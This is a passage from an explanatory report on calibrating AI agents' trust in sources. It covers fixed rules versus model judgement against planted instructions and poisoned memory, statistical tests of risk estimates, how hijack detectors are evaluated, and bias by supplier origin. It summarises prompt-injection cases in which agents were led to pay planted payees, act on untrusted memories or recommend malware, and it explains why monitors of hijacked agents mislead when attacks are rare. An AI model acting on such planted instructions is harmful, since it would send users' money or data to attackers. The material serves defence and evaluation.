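When the alternative is a refusal, PROVISO blocks the action if its estimated probability of harm is above a set level, much like the action threshold. In the skills test, however, Yan and colleagues chose the level that best balanced missed and false detections on earlier data. They call this step calibration, but it moves the cut-off without making the probabilities more accurate. The importer should set its own level based on what it could gain or lose.

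PROVISO needs labelled outcomes from the setting where it will work, and the researchers trained it separately for each benchmark. To choose between two full courses of action, it runs both in a copy of the environment. That takes extra time, and no real bank offers such a copy. Yan and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to fool PROVISO. If a thief took over the user's account, PROVISO would presumably treat the thief's requests as trusted.

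### Rules or judgement

The best argument for fixed rules is that an attacker can keep trying. Microsoft accepts that modern models are good at resisting planted instructions, but points out that "the agent only has to be wrong once." A rule produces the same result on the thousandth attempt as on the first, even if the attacker invents an emergency.

Rules also keep working when a company changes its model. Motwani notes that a company can't know in advance whether a model will respect labels, and that an update may change whether it does. For example, when only an untrusted memory was available for a payment or disclosure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna used it in 19 of 196 cases, while its GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 145 of 214.

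Rules may even give agents more freedom. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* argues that firm guarantees reduce the need for human intervention. For instance, if the importer's agent can pay only accounts in the register, it can make payments overnight without anyone approving each one.

The case for judgement is that a rule covers only the dangers its writer thought of. The install check missed the suspicious error message, and following the "latest version" rule would have meant recommending malware. Rules also depend on records that an attacker may be able to alter, as the planted payee entries showed. They can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes, as they did in the banking tests. A company that loses that much work will probably loosen the rules, which would undo much of the protection.

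Models are also improving. For the three current models that never paid or disclosed anything because of an untrusted memory, enforcement reduced successful attacks by at most one percentage point. If later models are equally careful against cleverer attacks, enforcement may no longer be worth the extra refusals it causes. Nobody has shown that yet, because Motwani's planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence.

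For now, fixed rules suit decisions where a reliable record exists, legitimate exceptions are rare and a mistake is hard to undo. These include where to send money, who receives passwords and which registries software may come from. Judgement suits questions that a list can't settle, such as whether the terms of a sale make sense, whether the advice in an error message is odd or whether an old version of a package was chosen for a reason.

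An agent can use both source rules and the model's judgement if the model may be stricter than the rules but never looser. If something about an invoice looks wrong, the model could then hold a payment that the rules allow, but it couldn't approve one that they forbid. Exceptions would have to come from a person, such as the finance clerk who updates the register. In the customs case, the harness could force any converter without a stored hash to run in isolation, while the model chooses the converter and checks the finished cargo list before sending it to the port.

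## Measuring whether the estimates are calibrated

Even with fixed rules, an agent has to rely on its own estimate of danger for some decisions, such as whether to open a file from a new customer. Nobody can judge such an estimate from a single file, so a company has to collect many estimates and compare them with what happened.

### Running the test

The test needs cases whose outcome somebody has already established, such as last year's attachments or a set of packages that reviewers have examined. It goes roughly like this:

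1. Collect the cases, including ones that the agent or a filter refused. A company that inspects only the files it accepted will never learn how many of the others were harmless.
2. Establish whether each item was harmful without using its origin. A scanner that marks down unknown senders would make an unknown sender look like a better warning sign than it is.
3. Show the agent only the origin cues, in the form that its harness would supply them, and hide the item itself.
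4. In one session, ask for the probability that the item is harmful. In a separate session, give the agent an ordinary task and see whether it uses the item.
5. Group the answers by kind of cue, and compare each group with its outcomes.

Some of the cases should be newer than the model's training data, because the model may have memorized famous attacks like the one on TanStack.

The sessions have to be separate because each question can affect the answer to the other. Models were much more suspicious of scam sites when asked about them directly, and Claude Mythos 5 lowered its estimate of the danger when Anthropic asked why it was going ahead. The order of the questions can also matter. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) told two older models that one of two hospital workers had performed surgery, and asked how likely that person was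 to be the doctor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 100% in all 210 sessions where it had first estimated how often doctors and nurses perform surgery, but typically answered 95% when it made those estimates last.

The agent also needs a fine enough scale. If it can answer only in whole percentages, it can't say 0.1%, so the prompt should allow answers such as "1 in 1,000". Answers of exactly zero are a warning sign, because by Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Both of Vitali and Banaji's models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at 0% in nearly every session.

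For the session with the ordinary task, the tester should state how much a good file is worth and how much harm a bad one would do. Those two values set the action threshold, the level of risk above which the agent shouldn't run the file. Suppose the threshold is 1%. If an agent puts the risk at 5% and runs the file anyway, it isn't acting on its estimate, so making the estimate more accurate wouldn't help. Better accuracy would help an agent that runs the file because it puts the risk at 0.1% when 5% of such files are harmful.

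### Scoring the answers

Suppose the importer tests its agent on 200 old files, of which 18 were harmful. (These figures are invented.) A reliability table compares the stated probabilities with the outcomes:

| Probability the agent gave | Files | Harmful files | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 10% | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 25% |

The agent is right about the first two groups and too alarmed about the third.

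The Brier score reduces the whole table to one number. Let *p* be the probability that the agent gave a file, and let *y* be 1 if the file was harmful and 0 if it was harmless. Then:

Brier score = the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the files

A perfect score is 0. If the agent gives a file a 2% chance of being harmful, the file adds 0.0004 to the sum if it is harmless and 0.96 if it is harmful. A file given a 50% chance adds 0.25 either way.

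Over the 200 files, the agent scores 0.087. An agent that gave every file the overall share of 9% would score 0.082, which is better. But if the importer replaces every answer of 50% with 25%, the agent's score falls to 0.074. The agent could already tell risky files from safe ones, but its exaggerated estimates made its score worse than if it had given every file the same estimate.

Researchers often also report the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the share of files that were harmful, weighted by the number of files in each group. Here it is 5 percentage points.

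Neither number shows which cue the agent misjudges. Suppose that 20 of the 40 files the agent rated at 50% came from unfamiliar senders and one of those was harmful, while the other 20 had a channel mismatch and nine were harmful. The agent's 50% was then about right for mismatches and ten times too high for unfamiliar senders. Changing all 40 answers to 25% would improve the Brier score but leave both groups wrong. One harmful file in 20 fits a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 25%, so the sample is too small to measure the rate for unfamiliar senders precisely but large enough to rule out 50%.

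### When harm is rare

In ordinary work the table may contain no harmful files. If a share *p* of cases is harmful, the chance of seeing *n* harmless ones in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 cases, that chance is about 5%. So after 3,000 cases without harm, the importer can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, but it can't tell 0.05% from 0.001%. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit. To measure a rate of about 0.1% to within a factor of two, the importer would need around 16,000 cases, about 16 of them harmful, and a small company may not receive that many files in a decade.

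The Brier score is also a poor guide when harm is rare. Suppose one file in 1,000 is harmful and an agent gives every file a 1% chance of being harmful. It overestimates the danger tenfold, but its Brier score is only 8% worse than that of an agent that says 0.1%. The logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, is more sensitive, and the same tenfold overestimate nearly doubles it. It also gives an infinite penalty to an agent that gives a harmful file a 0% chance of being harmful.

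### Correcting for too many harmful cases

Harmful cases are rare, so researchers usually fill a test with them. This gives them enough data, but the resulting probabilities have to be corrected before they apply to ordinary work.

Suppose half of the test cases are harmful. The agent puts one group of cases at 90%, and 90% of that group turn out to be harmful, so its answer is correct for this test. The odds are 9 to 1, and they were even before the agent saw any cues, so the cues have a likelihood ratio of 9. Where only one case in 1,000 is harmful, the same cues give odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. The general correction is:

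odds in real use = odds in the test × (base odds in real use ÷ base odds in the test)

The agent has to know whether the question is about the test or about real use. An agent that assumes ordinary conditions might answer 0.9% for these cases, which would be right in real use but look badly wrong on the test. The tester should therefore either tell the agent what share of the test cases is harmful, or ask about real use and convert the answers afterwards.

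The correction can greatly change a result. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of programs that check an agent's record of actions for signs of hijacking. In the test sets that mixed attacks with harmless cases, attacks made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained scored an attacked session above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of sessions were attacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be right.

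Some newer tests do include a correction. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests language models as monitors, reports what share of a monitor's flags would be right if 8% of cases were harmful. The 8% comes from the share of malicious requests among real users' queries. This is only a stand-in for the share of harmful behaviour, but it is far better than assuming that half of cases are harmful.

The formula assumes that only the share of harmful cases changes between the test and real use, but the harmless cases may differ too. When Abbasi and colleagues varied how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks, the share of correct alerts at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. None of the detectors they trained on one collection of agent records did better than chance on another. The importer's test should therefore include many harmless files that look odd, such as converters that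 honest freight clerks sent from private addresses.

A low false-alarm rate can be misleading for the same reason. In ScamWorld, the model most prone to flagging sites flagged 9% of honest sites and nearly every real scam. If one site in 100 is a scam, out of 10,000 sites the model would correctly flag about 100 and wrongly flag 891, so only about 10% of its warnings would be right.

Even the 9% is uncertain, because Wu and colleagues used only 53 honest sites. About five mistakes on 53 sites fit a true rate anywhere from 3% to 21%. Two other models made no mistakes on those sites, which shows only that their true rates are probably below about 5.5%. If their rates were 5.5%, only one in seven of their warnings would be right. When harm is rare, a tester who can run only a limited number of tests should usually use more of them on harmless cases.

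### Which sources models trust

Most published work on models and sources measures which source a model trusts more, which is easier than measuring whether it trusts each one by the right amount. *Whose Facts Win?* gives the clearest ranking. The researchers gave 13 models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, organisations and other subjects from an existing dataset, and attributed each fact in a pair to a different invented source. Overall, the models favoured government most and newspapers second, with private individuals and social media users below both. Eleven models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The rankings were also consistent, in that a model that favoured government over newspapers and newspapers over individuals also favoured government over individuals.

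Repeating a social media user's statement could reverse this ranking. Telling the models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped but usually didn't restore it. Combining further training of one small model with a prompt about credibility worked better. The combination cut the effect of repetition by 79% and kept 72.5% of the original preference when one statement came from a government source and the other had no source.

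In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model called one kind of source more credible when asked directly but favoured the other when choosing between conflicting facts. This is another reason to measure stated estimates and actions separately.

A model can rank consistently without being calibrated. The facts in this experiment were invented, so there was no outcome to compare with the models' choices. Even when a ranking is correct, the probabilities can be useless. Suppose 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5% of the files from three groups of suppliers are harmful, and an agent estimates 1%, 10% and 50%. It has the groups in the right order, but it would refuse nearly everything. Conversely, an agent that gives every file the correct overall rate is calibrated over the whole set but can't tell one supplier from another.

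Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, came closer by comparing a model's trust with an outside standard. They showed screenshots of the same articles under the names of eight news outlets to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can read images. They asked it whether the source was credible and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". The model's ranking of the outlets was close to that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that rates news outlets, with a rank correlation of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be as low as 0.26.

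The model also made some clear errors. Treated as probabilities, its scores gave The New York Times over a 99% chance of being credible, the National Enquirer about 1%, and the Daily Mail about 81%, though the rating site puts the Daily Mail in its low category. But Liao and Cao found that the scores changed with the wording of the question, while their order stayed much the same, so the scores can't serve as probabilities. Even a perfect correlation with the site's ratings wouldn't establish calibration, because a credibility rating doesn't measure how often an outlet's stories are false.

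The outlet's name also affected the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence in the article. The model could recognise good sourcing when asked directly, and telling it to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet removed 89% of the name's effect.

Good overall agreement with experts can hide errors about particular kinds of source. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) compared models' ratings of news sites with those of NewsGuard, another rating service, and found that models overrated or underrated outlets depending on their political orientation. When a site is unfamiliar, a model may judge it by its name. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) includes an example in which Llama 3.3 judged migrationcenter.co.uk partly by assuming that it specialised in British immigration. Media Bias/Fact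 Check gives the site a low rating. An attacker can choose a new site's name to influence the estimate of an agent that judges by names.

Ashkinaze and colleagues separated errors in a model's rating of a source from failures to use that rating. When the models rated a news site before answering, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' measured reliability, so the ratings were somewhat informative. The ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with how much the models then changed their answers. The models therefore misjudged many of the sites and only partly used their own ratings.

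### How good stated probabilities are

A harness could give the model a source's track record as a number instead of relying on the model's opinion of the source, but some models use such numbers poorly. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, raising a source's stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have multiplied the odds of its suggested answer by about 360. On average, it multiplied them by about 4 in the Qwen model and 1.5 in the Gemma model, both of which are very small.

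*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested a similar change with sources that always suggested a wrong answer. A Gemma model followed them 1.3% of the time when the prompt called them 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it called them 90% reliable. Qwen3-32B followed them at similar rates in both cases. The paper calls the effect sensitivity to stated reliability rather than calibration, because the percentages were only claims in a prompt.

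Arithmetic is much less of an obstacle than it was when GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people did. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models problems with a known correct answer, such as identifying an invented protein from a series of measurements. Models that answered without reasoning first generally broke Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models got the exact answer on the simpler problems, and when they could run code, they closely approximated answers that no formula gives. But the models were given the probabilities of the measurements. An agent judging a file has to find the base rate and likelihood ratios itself, so its estimate can be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

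Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' probabilities for future events contradicted each other. An agent that gives two mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities of 60% and 50% has made a mistake whatever happens. This check doesn't require knowing the outcomes, so it is useful when harm is rare. But an agent can pass it and still be badly calibrated. For example, it could give every stranger's file a 30% chance of being harmful and a 70% chance of being harmless.

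Agents are usually too confident about their own work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked a separate copy of each model how likely the finished work was to be correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
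| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this cut the expected calibration error from 42 percentage points to 30, but the estimates fell by nearly the same amount for good and bad work. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates cut the error to 1 point. However, the original estimates hardly separated successes from failures, so the corrected ones must have stayed close to 35% for nearly every task. Such estimates are accurate on average but give little help in deciding which work to check.

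The models in that experiment are about a year old, but other work from 2026 has similar results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was useful for ranking cases but consistently higher than their success rate, so a developer has to correct it before treating it as a probability. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that agents overestimated their results on average and that giving them more information about the task reduced the error.

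All three papers are about success, and it isn't obvious how the results carry over to harm. An agent that expects its plan to work may underestimate the danger of a file the plan needs. But models may also exaggerate danger when a question mentions it, as they did with some honest sites in ScamWorld.

### The closest existing test

No published study seems to have measured calibration on origin cues directly. Malik, Ahmad and colleagues came closest in *JEV vs. LLMs* (2026). They gave four models facts about 1,500 emails, but not the text, and asked each for a verdict and its confidence. One of the four, Jev 1.13, is a specialised model that returns only a decision and a probability, and the others are general language models.

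| Model | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.170 | 16 points |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.176 | 16 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.201 | 18 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.232 | 22 points |

Almost exactly half of the emails were phishing, so a model that answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Llama 4 Maverick barely beat that. All four models flagged too many emails. Jev's results imply that it flagged about two-thirds of them, including 38% of the legitimate ones. If only 5.6% of emails were malicious, as in Cloudflare's count, about 13% of Jev's flags would be correct.

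The experiment provides little evidence about origin cues. The sender's address was the only clear origin cue, and the models also saw the subject line, an urgency score, the number of spelling mistakes and a few other facts. Malik and colleagues didn't break the results down by type of cue, so the address may have helped, misled or made no difference. They ran each model once, and they had no documentation of how the dataset's creator had decided which emails were phishing.

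A direct test could use agent skills that human reviewers have already examined. The agent would see the publisher's account, its age, the repository and any signature, but none of the skill's files. The harmful cases would be the 157 malicious skills found among 98,380, although one attacker was responsible for more than half of them. A tester should count that attacker's skills as little more than one case, because an agent that recognised one of them by its origin would probably recognise them all.

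## Testing for stereotyping by origin

An agent stereotypes by origin when it makes mistakes because of the group it puts a source in. This is a narrower problem than bad calibration, since an agent that doubles its estimate of the danger for every file is badly calibrated but treats all senders alike. If the importer's agent is warier of files from foreign-owned freight firms than of files from domestic ones, it could be making any of three mistakes.

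An agent that is more suspicious of files from foreign-owned firms may be relying on an uninformative cue. If these firms send harmful files no more often than domestic ones, foreign ownership has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the agent's risk estimate. The agent may also be exaggerating a real difference, for example by treating foreign-owned firms as four times as risky as domestic ones when they are twice as risky. Or it may be ignoring direct evidence, for example by refusing a foreign-owned firm's file even after the file's hash has matched a copy that the importer already vetted.

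| Fault | Test | What reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Empty cue | Show the same item twice and change only its stated origin | A consistent difference, when the documented rates are equal |
| Exaggerated difference | Compare the agent's estimates with documented rates | A wider gap than the records support |
| Ignored evidence | Repeat the pair with the result of a clean inspection | Estimates that hardly fall, for one origin or both |

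Researchers use the matched pair in the first row most often. A difference between the two responses shows that origin affected the agent, but not that origin should have had no effect.

### The dispute over accurate generalisations

Hardly anyone defends using a cue that doesn't predict danger. The harder question is whether an agent may count a real difference between groups against a particular supplier, even without exaggerating it.

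Economists used to explain discrimination mainly by employers' dislike of certain groups. In 1972 Edmund Phelps showed that an employer with no such dislike could still treat equally good applicants differently. The employer sees a test score that is only partly reliable, so the best estimate of an applicant's ability mixes the score with the average for the applicant's group:

estimate = *r* × test score + (1 − *r*) × group average

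Suppose two applicants both score 90 on a test whose reliability is *r*, from 0 to 1, and their groups average 80 and 60. If *r* is 0.5, the employer's estimates of their ability are 85 and 75. If *r* is 0.9, they are 89 and 87. Economists call this statistical discrimination. The estimates are right on average, but a good applicant from the lower-scoring group loses out, and loses more when the test is less reliable. An agent that ignores a clean inspection treats *r* as zero.

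Kenneth Arrow added in 1973 that employers may create the group differences they believe in. If they expect a group's members to lack skills and therefore pay skilled members less, the members have less reason to acquire skills. Something similar could happen to a small freight firm. If every customer's agent refuses its files, the firm gains nothing by paying for signed releases, so its files stay unsigned and continue to look risky.

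Some philosophers think that an accurate inference can still wrong the person it is about. In Rima Basu's example, a waiter concludes from tipping statistics that a Black customer will tip badly. Basu argues that this belief wrongs the customer even if the statistics are correct. Many who share this concern accept moral encroachment, the view that a belief needs more evidence to be justified when holding it carries a moral risk. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger applies a similar idea to acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled when deciding what to do. On this view, the waiter may think a low tip is likely but shouldn't take it for granted, partly because such mistakes repeatedly harm the same people.

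Georgi Gardiner replies that the harm a belief would do doesn't affect how well the evidence supports it. Gardiner thinks ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong with most of these beliefs. For example, a statistic about tipping may support the claim that a low tip is likely, but not the outright belief that this customer will leave one.

Jessie Munton argues that someone can use an accurate generalisation and still be at fault, because they may be wrong about which cases it covers or what it depends on. Suppose 2% of last year's files from one country were harmful because one gang there sent nearly all of them. The figure is correct, but it is almost no help in judging a file from an established freight firm in that country, and it will be out of date once the police arrest the gang. The count of malicious agent skills has the same weakness because one attacker dominated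 it.

An agent that states probabilities can address much of this dispute in its decision rather than its estimate. It can report an honest 2% and weigh the harm to a wrongly refused supplier when deciding, which raises the probability of danger it needs before refusing. That seems better than lowering the estimate out of fairness, because other people may need the estimate for other purposes. It wouldn't satisfy Basu, who holds that a belief can itself wrong someone. Munton's objection also remains, since the agent still has to know whether the 2% applies to this supplier.

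### A supplier's record and its owner's nationality

The freight firm's 60 clean files are evidence about the firm itself, while its owner's nationality is at best evidence about a large set of firms, most of which have nothing to do with it. The firm can also improve its record by behaving well, but it can't change where its owner was born.

Choosing a comparison group is generally difficult, but it is fairly easy here. Once the agent knows the supplier, its history and the type of file, nationality is useful only if it makes the agent's predictions more accurate. An importer that wants to use nationality should be able to show that foreign-owned firms send more harmful files than domestically owned firms with equally good records.

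If somebody bought the freight firm last month, the people who built its record may have left, so the agent should give that record less weight, whether the buyer is foreign or domestic. If sanctions forbid the importer from making payments to certain countries, the agent should obey them, but they aren't evidence that a converter program contains malicious code.

### Suppliers that never get a chance

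An agent that refuses a supplier's files doesn't find out whether they were harmless, so it has no reason to start trusting that supplier.

Bad luck alone can lead an agent to stereotype by origin. Suppose 1% of the files from a group of suppliers are harmful, a rate the importer would find acceptable. The first ten files still have about a 10% chance of including a harmful one. If agents stop accepting files from the group when this happens, about one importer in ten will avoid these suppliers indefinitely.

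Language models seem prone to this. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) had agents delegate work over 50 rounds to one of two peers, one better than the other. In most of the 30 runs, an agent settled on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and almost never tried the other again. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) likewise found that models rarely rechecked an option they had rejected. Settings that made the models' output more random mostly changed how their behaviour looked and left the underlying strategy the same.

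The importer can't test whether its agent exaggerates the danger from the suppliers it avoids unless some of the refused files are run anyway. The harness can pick one in 20 of them at random, run each in isolation and record the result. This takes some computing time and will miss some malware.

### A worked case

Suppose 2% of files from foreign-owned firms are harmful and 1% of those from domestic firms. The agent estimates 30% and 10%. (All these figures are invented.)

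The agent puts the odds that a file is dangerous at 30 to 70 if it comes from a foreign-owned firm and 10 to 90 if it comes from a domestic firm. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.9. The true odds are 2 to 98 and 1 to 99, which gives a ratio of 2.0. The agent therefore exaggerates the difference between the groups and greatly exaggerates the danger from both.

| | Foreign-owned | Domestic | Odds ratio |
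|---|---|---|---|
| True share harmful | 2% | 1% | 2.0 |
| Agent's estimate | 30% | 10% | 3.9 |
| Only the overall level corrected | 3.75% | 1% | 3.9 |
| Only the gap corrected | 18% | 10% | 2.0 |

Now suppose the action threshold is 3%. At the true rates, the importer should accept both kinds of file. The agent refuses both, so a test of its actions alone would find that it treats the two groups equally. If a developer then corrects the overall level of the agent's risk estimates, it starts accepting domestic files but still refuses foreign ones. The correction makes the agent more accurate, but it also makes its treatment of suppliers less equal because the exaggerated gap now affects its decisions. A tester who had also asked for probabilities would have found that gap before the correction.

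To test whether the agent ignores evidence, the tester adds a clean scan that, as in the earlier example, should cut the odds to about a tenth. An agent that began at 30% for the foreign-owned firm and 10% for the domestic one should drop to about 4% and 1%. If it drops to 1% for the domestic firm but stays at 30% for the foreign-owned one, it is ignoring direct evidence only about the foreign-owned firm.

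A clean scan shouldn't close the gap, because the true rates after it are about 0.2% and 0.1%, and the odds ratio is still 2.0. But a matching hash should make the two estimates the same. The tester should use both kinds of inspection, since an agent that ignores origin after a weak scan is also making a mistake.

### Designing the pairs

The tester needs a varied set of real items, each in two versions that differ only in the stated origin, and a separate session for each version. A third version with no stated origin shows whether the agent is penalising one group or favouring the other. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of how a language model reviews scientific papers, is a useful example. It combined two genders, five ethnic groups, four levels of university prestige and ten academic fields, with four names for each combination, and added reviews in which the model was given no author.

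The tester needs several names per group because a name may suggest age, class or religion as well as nationality. If the tester uses only one, the agent may be reacting to something particular about that name. Swapping two names from the same group shows how much the agent's answers vary even when the group stays the same.

If a language model writes the two versions, it may put its own stereotypes into them. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), which tests software that screens job applicants, raises this concern about its own method and suggests that people review a sample.

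Changing one fact can also create an odd combination. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (2026) changes the country that sent a payment and leaves the rest of the transaction network unchanged. The paper acknowledges that this ignores how the country might be connected to that network. A supplier with a Brazilian address and only Norwegian customers may look strange even to an agent that has no bias against Brazil. Test pairs therefore work best when the item is equally plausible from either origin.

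When an agent chooses from a list, an item's position may affect the choice more than its supplier does. In earlier tests of equivalent tools, models often chose the first one listed over 90% of the time. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) controlled for position by showing every list of search results in every rotation, so that each item appeared once in each position.

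Only the pairs that get different treatment can show bias in the agent's actions. Suppose the tester runs 200 pairs and the agent treats both versions alike in 180. In the other 20, it refuses only the foreign version 15 times and only the domestic version five times. If origin had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 6 would occur about 12% of the time, so that result would be weak evidence. Testing 50 files is better than running one file 50 times, because the result for a single file may depend on something peculiar to it. A tester who compares 20 nationalities at the usual 5% standard should expect about one false finding if origin has no effect, and should correct for this.

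Documenting the real rates takes far more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2% and 1%, the importer would need about 2,300 files from each group. Few small companies have that many, so they would have to use someone else's figures and then ask Munton's question of whether those figures apply.

Averages over many runs can also hide a stereotype. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) identified agents only by numbers, which removed any stereotypes the models had learned in training. Stereotypes still developed within individual runs, but there was no consistent bias across runs. An agent with a long memory could similarly become biased against one supplier at one company and a different supplier at another. The importer can find this only by testing the agent with the memory it has built up.

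Finally, the tester should measure actions as well as ratings. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which news outlets, journals and shopping sites they preferred, then had them choose between items with the same content under different source names. How well the stated preferences matched the choices varied widely between models and types of source. Items close to the threshold are the most useful for testing actions, because a small bias can change the decision there.

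### Ratings of people and countries

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) reports one of the largest matched tests. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten descriptions of the author, including no author, "a person", a person from China, France or the United States, and various AI models, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

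With no author given, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the author was said to be a person from China. The largest overall fall was 6 percentage points, in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On international relations, agreement fell by 24 points in DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 in Grok 2 and under 3 in o3-mini. There was no visible effect on environmental topics, and on healthcare some models agreed less with Americans instead.

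The models' explanations suggest why. DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from a person from China, explaining that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's score for a statement on public healthcare similarly dropped from 95% to 0% when the author was American. Germani and Spitale think the models judge a statement by the views they expect from someone of the author's nationality, and don't think the results reflect hostility. This is still a fault, since the author's nationality doesn't make an argument better or worse. But the effect may not carry over to files, because a converter program expresses no political views that could conflict with its author's nationality.

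Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) tried to measure exaggeration directly in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*. They note that a model's picture of a nation can be biased relative to reality or relative to an ideal of equal treatment, and they measure bias relative to reality. Using 722 records from the UN Security Council, they tested four older or smaller models on the Council's five permanent members.

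In the clearest of the five tests, each model voted as a given country on 66 failed draft resolutions, and its votes were compared with the country's real ones. A model gained a point for supporting a resolution the country had opposed and lost one for the reverse, while changes to or from an abstention counted for half a point. All four models were more supportive when voting as Britain, France and the United States than those countries had been, with totals from 13 to 25. GPT-4o-mini was much less supportive when voting as China and Russia, scoring −30 for each, but the other three models were slightly more supportive than China had been.

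Part of this may come from a general habit of voting yes, which would raise the score of any country that had often objected. The differences between countries are therefore more informative than the totals, just as the odds ratio in the worked case was separate from the overall level.

Another of the tests is less convincing. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that one member had vetoed them, and asked which. The models named Russia between 240 and 584 times out of about 650. Choi and colleagues count these answers as bias because nobody had voted against the resolutions. But a model that knew which members often use the veto could reasonably name one of them. Because the models had to give a single name, a model might also name Russia every time even if it thought Russia only slightly more likely than the United States. A fairer test would ask for probabilities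 and compare them with each country's share of real vetoes.

Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Obscured but Not Erased*, tested how replacing nationalities with names affects a model's bias. They used an existing set of questions that invite stereotypes, such as which of two job candidates had links to organised crime. In one version of each question, the text doesn't reveal the answer, so the model should answer "unknown". The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer. The bias score is 0 if a model's errors don't lean towards the stereotype, and it rises as the errors lean further towards it and as their number grows.

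When the text didn't reveal the answer, GPT-4o scored 3.5% with nationalities and 0.6% with names. Claude Haiku, the worst of the six models, scored 29% and 9%. Taking out the word "Italian" therefore helps, but an Italian name can still bring back some of the stereotype. (Names are also imprecise, and Pelosio and colleagues note that Mohammed is now one of the most common names for babies in Britain.)

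When the text gave the answer, every model scored below 3% and most scored close to zero. Of the tests in these studies, this one comes closest to checking whether models ignore evidence, and they did well. But the extra sentence settled the question outright, as a matching hash would, so the results don't show whether a model gives the right weight to inconclusive evidence such as a clean scan.

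These studies show that an origin label can change a model's judgement of identical content, and that the effect varies with the topic and the model. None of them asked a model how dangerous something was, and most of the models they tested are old. They provide little basis for predicting which suppliers an agent would avoid or by how much.

### Tests closer to an agent's work

*MortarBench* (2026), a benchmark for mortgage assistants, offers a more direct test in financial screening. It had models pick out foreign transactions from bank statements and varied the sender's name on a wire transfer. The table shows how often the models classified the transfer as foreign. Each rate seems to come from ten names, so the rates are multiples of 10%.

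| Model | English personal names | Spanish names | Chinese names in characters | Chinese names in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 20% | 100% | 70% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20% | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30% | 80% | 100% | 90% |

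Many people with Spanish or Chinese names live and bank in the United States, so a name is weak evidence that a transfer came from abroad. Chinese characters on an American bank statement are perhaps better evidence, but they hardly justify 100%. GPT-5.5's answers changed with the script but not with the name, while Claude's changed with both. The average gap between English and other languages was larger with company names, at 65 points compared with 58.

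The effect depended on the question. When the question had nothing to do with foreign payments, replacing an American payment service with a foreign one made the models only about 3 points more likely to pick out the transaction. An agent that passes a test on routine questions may therefore still stereotype by origin when a task involves foreignness or risk.

*Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) translated 170 legitimate English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi and asked three models whether the emails were phishing.

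| Model | False alarms in English | Average after translation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 24.1% |
| Grok-3 | 24.1% | 43.3% |

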